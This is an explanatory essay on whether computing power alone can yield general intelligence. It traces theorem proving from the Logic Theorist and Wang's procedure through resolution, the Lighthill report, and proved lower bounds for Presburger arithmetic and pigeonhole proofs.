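# Whether computing power alone can produce general intelligence, and what theorem proving shows about brute force

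## The question and the arithmetic of search

Since the 1950s, researchers have disagreed about whether faster computers alone would produce machines capable of general reasoning. Sceptics usually cite theorem proving, in which a computer searches for mathematical proofs. The number of possible proofs grows so quickly with their length that a program trying them one by one gains little from a faster computer. The British mathematician James Lighthill pressed this point in a 1973 report on AI. Opponents of this view cite the past few decades, in which AI systems improved as they used more computing power. The computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from this record that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge, a conclusion he called "the bitter lesson".

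Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses. People measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations), machine time or money. Training compute is used once, to produce a model, while inference compute is used each time someone runs the finished model or a search program to get an answer. A system has general intelligence if it can solve new problems across many domains without being redesigned for each. A chess program that beats every human player does not meet that definition, and neither does a program that can only prove theorems.

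### Three claims about compute

The dispute often conflates three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that enough compute would suffice in principle, meaning that some program would produce general intelligence if it had unlimited time and memory. For particular kinds of problem, mathematics can settle whether unlimited compute is enough. Dean and Naibo (2024) explain the case of theorem proving in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*. A machine can list every possible proof from a given set of axioms and test each in turn, so it will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. If a statement has no proof, the machine may run forever. Results from the 1930s by Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing imply that no program can determine, for every statement of ordinary mathematics, whether it has a proof. Unlimited compute would therefore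 find every proof that exists without settling every question, but this doesn't tell us how long the search would take.

A much stronger claim is that compute suffices in practice, so that existing methods, with no new ideas, would produce general intelligence if run on machines that someone could build and pay for. We can test this by keeping a method fixed and increasing only the compute. The claim gains support if results keep improving towards the target, and loses support if they level off or if a later method succeeds with the same amount of compute on which the older one failed. It is not always clear what counts as a new idea. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats scaling and paradigm shifts as separate pathways beyond human-level AI. Yet it attributes most past gains in the efficiency of algorithms to an accumulation of small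 changes, and only a minor part to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A smooth trend in results may therefore depend on hundreds of minor inventions.

Testing the historical claim that compute is the main driver of progress requires separating growth in compute from improvements in algorithms. According to Genewein and colleagues, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Algorithmic progress, which gives the same result for less compute, has contributed a further factor of about 3 a year. They multiply these factors to get roughly tenfold annual growth in what they call effective compute. Hardware and spending alone account for a little under fourfold, so citing the tenfold figure as evidence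 for the power of machines wrongly credits them with the gains from better algorithms.

Compute could drive most of a field's progress and still not be enough in practice, because the field may stall whenever nobody comes up with a new method.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. A proof checker is a program that checks that each step obeys the rules. Lean is a widely used language for writing such proofs.

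Checking a proof takes relatively little computation because the work grows with the proof's length and no step requires guessing. This holds even for proofs too long for anyone to read through. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that models from the AI company Anthropic had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities around Lean and its library Mathlib have verified it. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, which covers a different result, explains that Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the formal files,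 but people still have to judge whether that statement matches what the paper claims.

Finding a solution can take far more work than checking one. Suppose a logical formula has n variables, each either true or false, and we want to know whether some setting of them makes the whole formula true. Anyone can test a proposed setting by putting in the values. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) notes that the obvious way to find one is to try all 2^n settings, which for 100 variables is about 10^30. Cleverer programs do far better on many formulas, but testing a single setting is still trivial by comparison.

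Some answers are also much easier to check than others. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, and anyone with the data could add up its length. Proving that no shorter route existed meant ruling out every other route. That took until May 2004, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. A route is a short certificate that a given distance is achievable, but nobody knows a form of certificate that is always short when the distance is not achievable.

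P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Here "quick" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. In December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the question as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review. Most specialists expect the answer to be no, but no one has proved that solving is harder in general than checking.

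Mathematical proof brings a further difficulty, which Dean and Naibo describe as unbounded search. A formula with n variables has exactly 2^n candidate settings, but a short mathematical statement may have only very long proofs, and no computable rule can give an upper limit in advance on the length of the shortest one. If such a rule existed, a program could try every proof up to the limit and report "unprovable" when none worked. The program could then determine, for every statement, whether it is provable, which no program can do.

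Dean and Naibo conclude that finding proofs will stay inherently difficult for computers, however much AI advances. They raise the weak point in this conclusion themselves. The theorems concern the infinite class of all statements, whereas mathematicians work on a small and unusual selection, which may be easier than statements in general. Primality testing is a precedent, since numbers of the form 2^m − 1 have long had a special test that is much faster than the general methods. Only attempts to answer the questions people care about can show whether they have comparable shortcuts.

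### What a blind search costs

Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, defines a brute-force search as one that uses only the starting state, the permitted moves and a test for a solution. For a theorem prover, the starting state is the axioms and the moves are the rules of inference. The branching factor b is the number of choices at each step, and the depth D is the number of steps on the shortest path to a solution. A brute-force search to depth D takes about b^D steps.

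The rule follows from counting. There are b states one step from the start, b × b two steps away, and b^D at depth D. The earlier rows add little, because a fraction (b − 1)/b of the whole tree lies on the bottom row, or nine tenths for b = 10, according to the University of Texas course note *Cost of Iterative Deepening*. Visiting the states in a different order does not help in the worst case. Korf's argument is that if a blind program skips even one state at depth D, the only solution could be there, and the program has no information that would reveal it.

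This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Another Texas course note, *Combinatoric Explosion*, uses chess as an example. With about 30 possible moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means examining 30^10 positions, or about 6 × 10^14. At one position per microsecond, that takes more than 18 years.

The usual remedy is a heuristic, a hand-written or learned rule for deciding which choices to try first or drop. Suppose each step of a proof offers ten choices and the search can test 10^18 candidates, which would take a thousand machines about twelve days at a billion candidates per second each. The table compares a faster machine with a heuristic that leaves two of the ten choices at each step.

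| Choices per step (b) | Budget in steps | Depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^18 | 18 |
| 10 | 10^21 (machine 1,000 times faster) | 21 |
| 2 | 10^18 | about 60 |
| 2 | 10^21 (machine 1,000 times faster) | about 70 |

A machine s times faster can search log s / log b steps deeper, so exponential growth in compute increases depth only linearly. Genewein and colleagues give a rate of 1.5 times a year for hardware improvement. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement takes about 17 years and adds three steps when b is 10. Reaching depth 60 without the heuristic would require a machine 10^42 times faster, which would take about 240 years at the same rate. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether AI as a whole behaves this way. Each equal gain in ability might require multiplying compute by the same factor again, or ability might grow in proportion to compute, and these possibilities lead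 to very different forecasts.

For a theorem prover that works forward from the axioms, a constant b understates the work, because the prover can use every statement it derives in later steps. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) illustrates this with an example it calls silly. Start with k statements and, in each round, join every pair from the round before with "and". The number of statements then grows roughly as k, k^2, k^4, k^8 and so on. If k is 10, a budget of 10^18 is enough for four rounds, which produce about 10^16 statements. The fifth round needs 10^32, so a machine 1,000 times faster would also stop after the fourth.

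### What a heuristic can and cannot save

On small problems, heuristics do reduce search on the scale that the table suggests. A lecture slide from the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, *Effective Branching Factor*, compares a blind search with two heuristics on problems whose solutions lie 14 steps deep. The blind search took 3,473,941 nodes, the weaker heuristic 539 and the better one 113. The effective branching factor fell from 2.83 to 1.44 with the weaker heuristic and 1.23 with the better one.

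Extending these figures to deep problems would be rash. *Time complexity of iterative-deepening-A\**, an analysis of a standard heuristic algorithm that Korf introduced in his 1985 paper, finds that in the long run the heuristic only shortens the effective depth by a constant and leaves the branching factor at its brute-force value. The slide's figures for the weaker heuristic fit this, since its effective branching factor rises from 1.33 at depth 8 to 1.44 at depth 14. If a heuristic took ten steps off the depth in the worked example, the original machine would reach depth 28, far short of 60. To reach 60, a heuristic has to eliminate eight choices in ten at every step, however deep the search goes.

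A heuristic that eliminates choices may also discard the only correct path. Suppose that a single path of 60 steps leads to a proof and that the heuristic keeps the right choice 99 times in 100, independently at each step. The whole path then survives with a probability of 0.99^60, or about 55 per cent. If the heuristic is right only 95 times in 100, the probability drops below 5 per cent. A program that has lost the path will search everything that remains without finding the proof. The odds improve when a statement has many different proofs. A program can also avoid the risk by using the heuristic only to decide what to try first, but then it may still need the full b^D steps in a bad case. Korf's algorithm avoids the risk by using an estimate of the remaining distance that is never too high, and he proves that it then always finds an optimal solution if one exists.

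Much of the disagreement about compute is about where good heuristics come from. If people have to think of them, the table suggests that better ideas matter more than faster machines. But a program can also use training compute to learn heuristics from examples or from its own attempts. Where that works, a larger training budget lowers b, and money spent on training adds far more depth than the same money spent on a faster blind search.

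### Nine cases

Nine cases bear on these claims. The first theorem provers, and Lighthill's verdict on them, are evidence of what search with little guidance could do on early machines. Mathematicians have proved that the computation needed for some logical problems grows explosively, and these results show how much of the pessimism rests on theorems and which methods those theorems cover. Mechanical search has also solved several open problems in mathematics, which test whether the explosion is as severe in particular instances as it is in general.

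Estimates of how much computing would be enough for general intelligence try to quantify the claim that computing power is sufficient in principle. Chess and Go let researchers compare hand-written knowledge, search and learning under fixed rules. The growth of language models is the main test of whether compute has driven progress, because researchers have tried to measure the contributions of hardware and algorithms separately. The ARC puzzles, small visual problems that each follow an unfamiliar rule, test whether more compute brings general reasoning without new methods.

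The remaining cases return to mathematics. Language models that write machine-checked proofs combine a learned heuristic with a checker that is reliable and takes little compute, so the arithmetic of blind search should matter least for them. In September 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced a result on a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. This result is a test of how far such methods can go and how much of their success is due to compute.

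## The first theorem provers and the Lighthill report

### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon designed the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to look for proofs roughly as a person does. It worked in propositional logic, which deals only with connectives such as "not", "or" and "implies". The theorems it tried to prove came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

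The program worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) describes its methods. It first checked whether the target matched an axiom or an earlier theorem once suitable expressions replaced the variables. If not, it looked for a known theorem of the form "p implies q" in which q matched the target, and p then became a new problem. For a target of the form "p implies r", it could also look for a known theorem "p implies q" and then try to prove "q implies r". Working backwards is itself a heuristic, because the program never spends time on statements unconnected to the target.

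Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students ran the first version of the Logic Theorist by each acting as a component of the machine. In August 1956 a later version produced its first proof on JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation. Newell, Shaw and Simon then gave it the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia* to prove. For each one, it could use all the preceding theorems, including any it had failed to prove. It proved 38, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than the published one. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the program's creators wrote an article about this proof and listed the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined it.

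Most of the 14 failures occurred because the program ran out of time or memory, so it might have proved some of those theorems on a larger computer. But Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that the program's methods could not prove theorem 2.13, however long it ran, and they suspected the same of one other theorem.

Newell, Shaw and Simon contrasted the Logic Theorist with what they called the British Museum algorithm, which generates every possible proof until one ends in the desired statement. They estimated that this algorithm would take thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45 (if "P or Q" is false, then P is false), which the Logic Theorist proved in 12 minutes. Even if the algorithm took only 1,000 years, the heuristics made the search more than 40 million times faster.

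### Wang's complete procedure

The logician Hao Wang objected that the British Museum algorithm was a particularly bad comparison. His *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) described a procedure for propositional logic that does not imitate a person and always stops with either a proof or a counterexample.

The procedure works on pairs of lists. A pair is true if some formula in the left-hand list is false or some formula in the right-hand list is true. Each rule removes one connective and leaves one or two simpler pairs, until only single letters remain. If every remaining pair has a letter that appears in both lists, the original formula is a theorem. The steps for theorem 2.45 are as follows.

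| Step | Left-hand list | Right-hand list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | not (P or Q) | not P |
| 1 | (empty) | not P; P or Q |
| 2 | P | P or Q |
| 3 | P | P; Q |

P is now on both sides, which completes the proof. The first remaining connective always determines the next step, so the program needs no trial and error.

Wang ran the program on an IBM 704 in the summer of 1958. In his paper, he compared the program's running times with those Newell, Shaw and Simon had reported for the Logic Theorist.

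| Task | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.45 | 12 minutes | about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | no proof after 23 minutes | about 6 seconds |
| The 52 theorems | 38 proved | all proved in under 5 minutes |

Wang's program spent most of its running time reading in the problems and printing the proofs. Proving the 52 theorems took less than half a minute, and theorem 2.45 took less than a quarter of a second. The two programs ran on different computers, so the ratio of their times reflects the machines as well as the methods. The difference in machines may also explain some of the Logic Theorist's 14 failures, but not its failure on theorem 2.13, which it could not have proved on any computer. Wang's procedure was certain to find every proof, given enough time and memory.

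Wang acknowledged that people would call the comparison unfair because the approaches were so different. Davis (2001), in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, largely agrees that Wang had misread the purpose of the Logic Theorist, whose creators wanted a theory of human problem solving rather than an efficient way to find proofs. But Davis thinks they invited Wang's criticism by giving the impression that the only alternative to heuristics was an absurd algorithm.

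Wang's procedure is still subject to combinatorial explosion. Some of its rules replace one pair of lists with two, so a formula with n connectives of the relevant kind can lead to as many as 2^n pairs. The theorems in *Principia* are too short for this to matter. A second program of Wang's proved theorems quickly but had no good way to tell which were interesting. In an hour it formed and tested about 14,000 formulas and stored about 1,000 of them as nontrivial theorems. Wang found the result disappointing because his crude criteria for triviality let through too many uninteresting theorems.

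### Gilmore, Davis and Putnam

Most of mathematics needs more than propositional logic. First-order logic adds variables that stand for objects, and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". No program can decide every such statement, but Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand each gave a method for constructing a proof of any statement that is logically true, as *Logic and Logic Programming* (1992) recounts. The first programmers to work on first-order logic implemented Herbrand's method.

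The method assumes that the statement is false and looks for a contradiction. Suppose we want to prove that if a is even, then (a·b)·c is even. The program starts with three clauses, each of which is a single fact or a list of alternatives:

1. x is not even, or x·y is even (for all x and y).
2. a is even.
3. (a·b)·c is not even.

The program then replaces x and y with particular terms, such as a or b·c. This leaves no variables, so the program can test the results as propositional logic. Herbrand proved that if the statement is logically true, some finite set of such replacements yields a contradiction. His theorem does not identify that set, so the early programs tried every possible replacement, beginning with the simplest terms.

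| Nesting of products | Terms available | Ways to fill in x and y |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 9 |
| up to 1 | 12 | 144 |
| up to 2 | 147 | 21,609 |
| up to 3 | 21,612 | about 467 million |

This proof needs only two replacements: a for x and b for y, and a·b for x and c for y. The second contains a product, so a program working through the table has to generate 144 versions of the first clause to be sure of including both. Proving that ((a·b)·c)·b is even would require 21,609 versions.

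Paul Gilmore wrote one of the first such programs, also for the IBM 704. It proved moderately complicated sentences in up to two minutes. It tested for contradictions by multiplying out the alternatives into separate cases, and a second explosion, in the number of these cases, held it back. With 144 clauses of two alternatives each, there can be as many as 2^144 cases, or about 2 × 10^43.

Davis and Putnam removed much of this work in 1960 with a procedure that simplifies the clauses directly. Under one of its rules, if a clause has only one alternative, that alternative must be true. In the example, a is even, so the first replacement makes a·b even, and the second makes (a·b)·c even, which contradicts the third clause. The program finds this contradiction without splitting into cases. Davis and Putnam reported that Gilmore's program had run for 21 minutes on one formula without a result,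 while a person using their method solved it by hand in 30 minutes.

George Logemann and Donald Loveland then worked with Davis to turn the method into a program, which they described in *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving*. One of the original rules used too much memory, so they replaced it with a rule that tries each truth value of a variable in turn and keeps the postponed cases on tape. Modern SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some setting of the variables makes a formula true, still use a version of this procedure. A passage quoted in Dangling Pointers' blog post *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory* reports that the early program's success sometimes depended on how the punched cards containing the clauses were shuffled, since a bad order could exhaust the memory.

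Davis recalls that he and Putnam had thought the propositional test was the main obstacle, an assumption he later called rather naive. The new program solved the second explosion by doing that test very efficiently, but it still proved nothing very interesting because the first explosion remained, and the program spent its time on irrelevant terms.

Wang had more success with the first-order theorems in *Principia*. His programs eventually proved all of the book's nearly 400 purely logical theorems, both propositional and first-order. They could do this because every one of these theorems can be rewritten with all the "for all" variables before all the "there exists" variables, and there is a procedure that decides every statement of that form. Wang concluded that the theorems people actually prove use only a small part of what a field's language can express. His result supports Dean and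 Naibo's reservation about their own argument, that the statements mathematicians care about may be easier than statements in general.

### Resolution

The logician Dag Prawitz proposed in 1960 that a program should generate terms only when it needs them. John Alan Robinson built on this idea and on the work of Davis and Putnam. The program in his 1963 paper still needed users to supply terms when its simplest rule failed, and he conjectured that finding these terms was the really creative part of constructing a proof. In 1965 he published a method that finds them mechanically.

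Robinson's method has a single rule, called resolution. It takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, and combines the rest of both into a new clause. The statements can differ at first, because a procedure called unification compares them piece by piece and finds the most general replacement of variables that makes them the same.

In the example, clause 1 contains "x·y is even" and clause 3 is "(a·b)·c is not even". Unification matches these by replacing x with a·b and y with c, which leaves "a·b is not even" from clause 1. Resolving that with clause 1 again replaces x with a and y with b, which leaves "a is not even". This contradicts clause 2 and completes the proof in three resolutions. The program generated only the two useful replacements, not the other 142. If the statement has one more factor, as in ((a·b)·c)·b, the proof takes one more resolution, whereas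 the table of blind replacements grows from 144 entries to 21,609.

The saving came from unification, not from faster hardware. Davis points out, as do Moews and Shrager, that the essence of unification was already in Herbrand's 1930 thesis. When Moews got the 1956 version of the Logic Theorist to work on a modern computer, the program went into an endless loop because it kept replacing a variable with an expression that contained the same variable. He stopped the loop by restricting substitution, but notes that a fully correct treatment requires unification.

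Resolution is complete for first-order logic, so it will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it does not specify which clauses to combine. In the example, clause 1 also resolves with clause 2, giving "a·y is even", and with a second copy of itself, giving "x is not even, or (x·y)·z is even". These new clauses resolve with clause 1 and with each other, producing more clauses without end.

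The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clauses. Suppose a program has 1,000 clauses and one pair in a hundred can resolve. There are about 500,000 pairs, so the first round adds 5,000 clauses. The second round adds about 180,000 and the third more than 170 million. Unification had dealt with the explosion of terms, but according to Davis, it soon became clear that bare resolution could easily produce many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof.

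Researchers responded with rules about what to resolve first. One, unit preference, favours clauses with a single alternative because they produce shorter results. Another, the set-of-support strategy, typically requires every resolution to involve the negated goal or something derived from it. In the example, this rules out combining clause 1 with clause 2 or with itself, leaving only the three useful steps. The strategy amounts to searching backwards from the theorem, as the Logic Theorist did. Both rules helped and needed no knowledge of the proof's subject, but neither could reliably pick out the useful clauses once a problem had many axioms.

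### The predictions of 1958

In a 1958 paper, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music of real aesthetic value. None of this had happened by 1968. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, nearly thirty years after their deadline.

Their predictions are weak evidence about computing power, since they expected progress to come mainly from heuristics and did not claim that faster machines would be enough. The failure shows that the heuristics of the 1950s did not extend from short logic exercises to harder problems as readily as their inventors hoped.

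### Lighthill's charge and McCarthy's reply

By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research, and the Edinburgh group was pressing for a DEC-10, the American computer that most researchers in the United States used. The council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, for an independent view. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey early in 1973 as the *Lighthill Report*, with comments by Sutherland and other specialists.

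Lighthill singled out the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. Theorem proving was a leading example. Researchers in the 1950s had hoped to run the complete proof methods of mathematical logic on computers, but the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He reported that those most involved in the work now said so themselves.

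Lighthill also argued that only heuristic methods had proved effective, by which he meant programs that draw on a large store of human experience with the type of problem they solve. He concluded that the intelligence in such a program was human, and that the computer contributed speed and reliability. Chess programs played at the level of an experienced club player, and he credited even this mainly to the people who had devised the formula for evaluating positions. If he was right, every new field would need its own supply of human knowledge, and no amount of computing power would turn these programs into a general intelligence.

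Lighthill supported research on practical automation and on computer models of the brain, but not the work on general-purpose robots and problem solvers that was supposed to connect the two. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied in the same volume that this work was basic research with its own aim of finding the general principles of intelligent behaviour. The overview published with the report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost a decade, both among British academics and at the funding body. Research continued, but no one attempted another major programme until September 1982.

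John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", answered Lighthill in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally means any device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about what general-purpose heuristics could do for theorem proving. He also disputed Lighthill's account of chess, arguing that experiments had shown that choosing which lines of play to examine mattered even more than evaluating the final positions, so progress came largely from controlling the search.

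Lighthill and McCarthy agreed that successful programs needed detailed knowledge of their subject. Lighthill treated this as a reason to doubt that general methods would ever work, while McCarthy saw it as an unsolved research problem, since people would have to find good ways to represent knowledge in a computer before machines could acquire it for themselves. McCarthy has the stronger case on whether early researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion, because the Logic Theorist was designed to avoid the British Museum search. But he could not point to a general method that had overcome the explosion.

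### Machines or methods

Lighthill was right about computing power for the programs he had in mind. In the worked example, a machine that could barely handle products nested two deep would need to be more than 20,000 times faster to handle products nested three deep.

New methods achieved gains that hardware could not have matched for decades. A British Museum search would have needed at least a thousand years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang's program proved it in less than a quarter of a second, more than 10^11 times faster. Wang's computer accounts for some of this gain, but the two machines were only a few years apart. Hardware would take more than 60 years to improve by a factor of 10^11 at the rate Genewein and colleagues give, 1.5 times a year.

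Unification is a difficulty for the other half of Lighthill's argument. It uses no human experience of any particular subject, yet it greatly reduces the amount of search in any subject that first-order logic can express. So a general method could reduce the combinatorial explosion a great deal, even though none available in 1973 reduced it enough.

Lighthill's case was weaker on learning, where he relied on what programs could do in 1972. He thought machines could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and that reading handwriting was completely out of reach. Computers now routinely recognise speech from large vocabularies and read handwriting, using methods that learn from many examples. Lighthill was more careful about dates than many of the people he criticised. He reported a widely held view that highly general learning systems with a large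 store of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and he declined to speculate beyond that century.

Nobody in this period ran the same prover on a series of much larger machines to see how far it would get. The record therefore counts against the idea that the methods of the 1950s and 1960s needed only somewhat faster computers, but it leaves open what other methods might do with far more computing power. Lighthill also cited no proof that the combinatorial explosion was unavoidable. Michael Rabin argued in 1974 that it is unavoidable for some logical problems, and others later proved that certain formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs.

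## Logical problems whose cost is proved to explode

When a theorem prover runs out of time, a better program might still have succeeded. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every method of a given kind needs at least a certain number of steps. Mathematicians have found lower bounds for two very simple problems. One bound applies to every possible method for deciding statements in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. The other applies to proofs of the pigeonhole principle, which says, for example, that three pigeons cannot occupy two holes without sharing. This second bound holds for resolution, the rule behind many early provers, but not for a slightly richer system.

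### Arithmetic with addition only

Presburger arithmetic consists of statements about whole numbers that use only addition, comparison and the logical words "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". It can double a number by adding it to itself, but it cannot multiply two unknown numbers, so it cannot define the primes. It can express that coins worth 3 and 5 can make any amount from 8 upwards. For every x of at least 8, there exist non-negative a and b such that x = a + a + a + b + b + b + b + b.

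Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a mechanical procedure can decide every such sentence. The procedure removes the variables one at a time, replacing each condition with an equivalent one that has one fewer variable. For example, "there exists a y greater than a and less than b" becomes "a + 1 is less than b". When no variables are left, the procedure only has to do arithmetic on particular numbers.

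The formula can grow each time a variable is removed. If y must be greater than each of ten quantities and less than each of ten others, the replacement needs a condition for every pair, or 100 conditions. If half of those set a lower limit on the next variable and half an upper limit, removing it leaves 2,500. The next two removals could leave about 1.6 million and then 600 billion. Partly for this reason, programs also use different methods. *Algebraic Reasoning Meets Automata in Solving Linear Integer Arithmetic (Technical Report)* (2024) describes one that translates formulas into simple abstract machines.

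Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, showed that no decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic can avoid an explosion in the number of steps. According to the 1998 edition, there is a constant c > 0 such that every decision procedure needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of length n, for every sufficiently large n.

The proof works because a short sentence about addition can describe a very long computation. A method that decided all such sentences much faster than the bound allows could be used to find the outcome of long computations without running them. An argument related to Turing's shows that no program can do this in general.

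| cn | Steps needed on some sentence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2^32, or about 4 × 10^9 |
| 6 | 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19 |
| 7 | 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38 |
| 10 | 2^1024, or about 2 × 10^308 |

A computer that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 by now. Each increase of 1 in cn squares the number of steps, so faster machines help even less than they do in a blind search. The 10^18 steps this computer performs in one second are enough for cn = 5.9, and a machine 1,000 times faster would reach only 6.1 in the same time.

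Better guidance does not help either, because the bound also applies to an imaginary machine that guesses correctly whenever it has a choice. It applies as well to the length of the shortest proofs from any complete set of easily recognised axioms, so even a perfect heuristic would lead to a proof too long to write down.

The theorem proves only that some sentences of each length are this hard. It doesn't specify the constant c, which determines how long sentences must be before the bound matters in practice. If c were 0.01, for example, cn would reach 10 only for sentences of 1,000 symbols.

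Restricted sentences can be much easier to decide. The coin example switches once from "for every" to "there exist". Fürer (1982), in *The complexity of presburger arithmetic with bounded quantifier alternation depth*, found that if the number of switches has a fixed limit, the computation required is one exponential lower, roughly 2^(cn) instead of 2^(2^(cn)). The running time of Presburger's own procedure grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, but *An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic* (2024) describes an improved procedure that removes a whole block of "there exist" variables in singly exponential time.

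### Pigeons and holes

The pigeonhole principle is that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. To turn it into a problem for a theorem prover, we write a formula for the opposite, that they can, and ask the prover to derive a contradiction. For three pigeons, A, B and C, and two holes, the formula has six variables. The variable A1 means that pigeon A is in hole 1, and the other five work in the same way.

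| Requirement | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Every pigeon has a hole | A1 or A2; B1 or B2; C1 or C2 |
| No two pigeons share hole 1 | not A1 or not B1; not A1 or not C1; not B1 or not C1 |
| No two pigeons share hole 2 | not A2 or not B2; not A2 or not C2; not B2 or not C2 |

Four resolution steps show that pigeon A cannot be in hole 1.

| Step | Clauses combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "B1 or B2" with "not A1 or not B1" | not A1 or B2 |
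| 2 | step 1 with "not B2 or not C2" | not A1 or not C2 |
| 3 | step 2 with "C1 or C2" | not A1 or C1 |
| 4 | step 3 with "not A1 or not C1" | not A1 |

Four similar steps show that A cannot be in hole 2, and two more produce a contradiction with "A1 or A2". The whole proof takes ten steps.

Larger versions need much longer resolution proofs. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial in the length of these formulas bounds the length of their shortest resolution proofs. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, state the result more precisely. With n holes, the formula has about n^2 variables and n^3 clauses, but every resolution proof needs at least 2^(dn) steps for some fixed d above zero, once n is large enough. This bound applies to even the shortest proof, so it holds however well a program chooses which clauses to combine.

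Nordström and de Rezende explain the bound with a game invented by Pavel Pudlák. A defendant claims that all the pigeons fit, and a forgetful prosecutor asks questions like "Is pigeon 4 in hole 7?" The prosecutor keeps notes, can cross some out, and follows a book with one page for every set of notes that might arise. A short resolution proof could be turned into a short book that always leads to a contradiction, because each clause in the proof needs at most two pages.

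The defendant can prevent any short book from working. Before the trial, the defendant secretly puts a quarter of the pigeons in random holes, then gives answers that fit this arrangement for as long as possible. To win, the prosecutor must at some point hold detailed notes on at least n/4 pigeons. Each page of such notes agrees with only a tiny fraction of the possible secret arrangements, so a book that covers all of them needs exponentially many pages.

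People find the pigeonhole principle obvious because they count the pigeons and the holes. Resolution has only clauses about particular pigeons in particular holes, and none for how many there are. Buss and Turán (1988) proved in *Resolution Proofs of Generalized Pigeonhole Principles* that resolution needs exponentially long proofs even with, for example, twice as many pigeons as holes.

### An idea that removes the cost

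The Canadian computer scientist Stephen Cook found short proofs in a system called extended resolution. It works like ordinary resolution, except that a proof may also introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones.

Cook's abbreviations describe what happens when we take away the last pigeon and the last hole. If a remaining pigeon was in the hole that has gone, it moves to the hole that the removed pigeon has left. In the small example, we remove pigeon C and hole 2 and define two new variables:

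- A* means "A1, or both A2 and C1".
- B* means "B1, or both B2 and C1".

From the original clauses, the proof derives A*, B* and "not A* or not B*". Together these encode two pigeons fitting into one hole, which is a contradiction. With more pigeons, the proof repeats the reduction until only two pigeons and one hole remain. Each reduction takes on the order of n^3 clauses and the whole proof on the order of n^4, according to *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022).

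Suppose that resolution proofs double in length with each extra hole. A machine that can write proofs 1,000 times longer than before can then handle ten more holes with resolution, or between five and six times as many holes with Cook's proofs. The abbreviations in Cook's proofs remove the exponential growth, which better hardware cannot do for resolution.

Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, used the pigeonhole principle to show how abbreviations keep the formulas in a proof from growing exponentially. Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, showed that abbreviations are not essential by finding polynomial-size proofs in ordinary textbook systems of propositional logic, which allow more complicated formulas than resolution does.

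The best general SAT solvers still need exponential time on these formulas because, as Grosof and colleagues explain, they essentially search only for resolution proofs. A few specialised programs now find proofs whose length grows roughly as n^3. Grosof and colleagues constructed a shorter proof by hand, with about 2.5n^3 clauses, by combining Cook's reduction with a more compact way of stating that no two pigeons share a hole.

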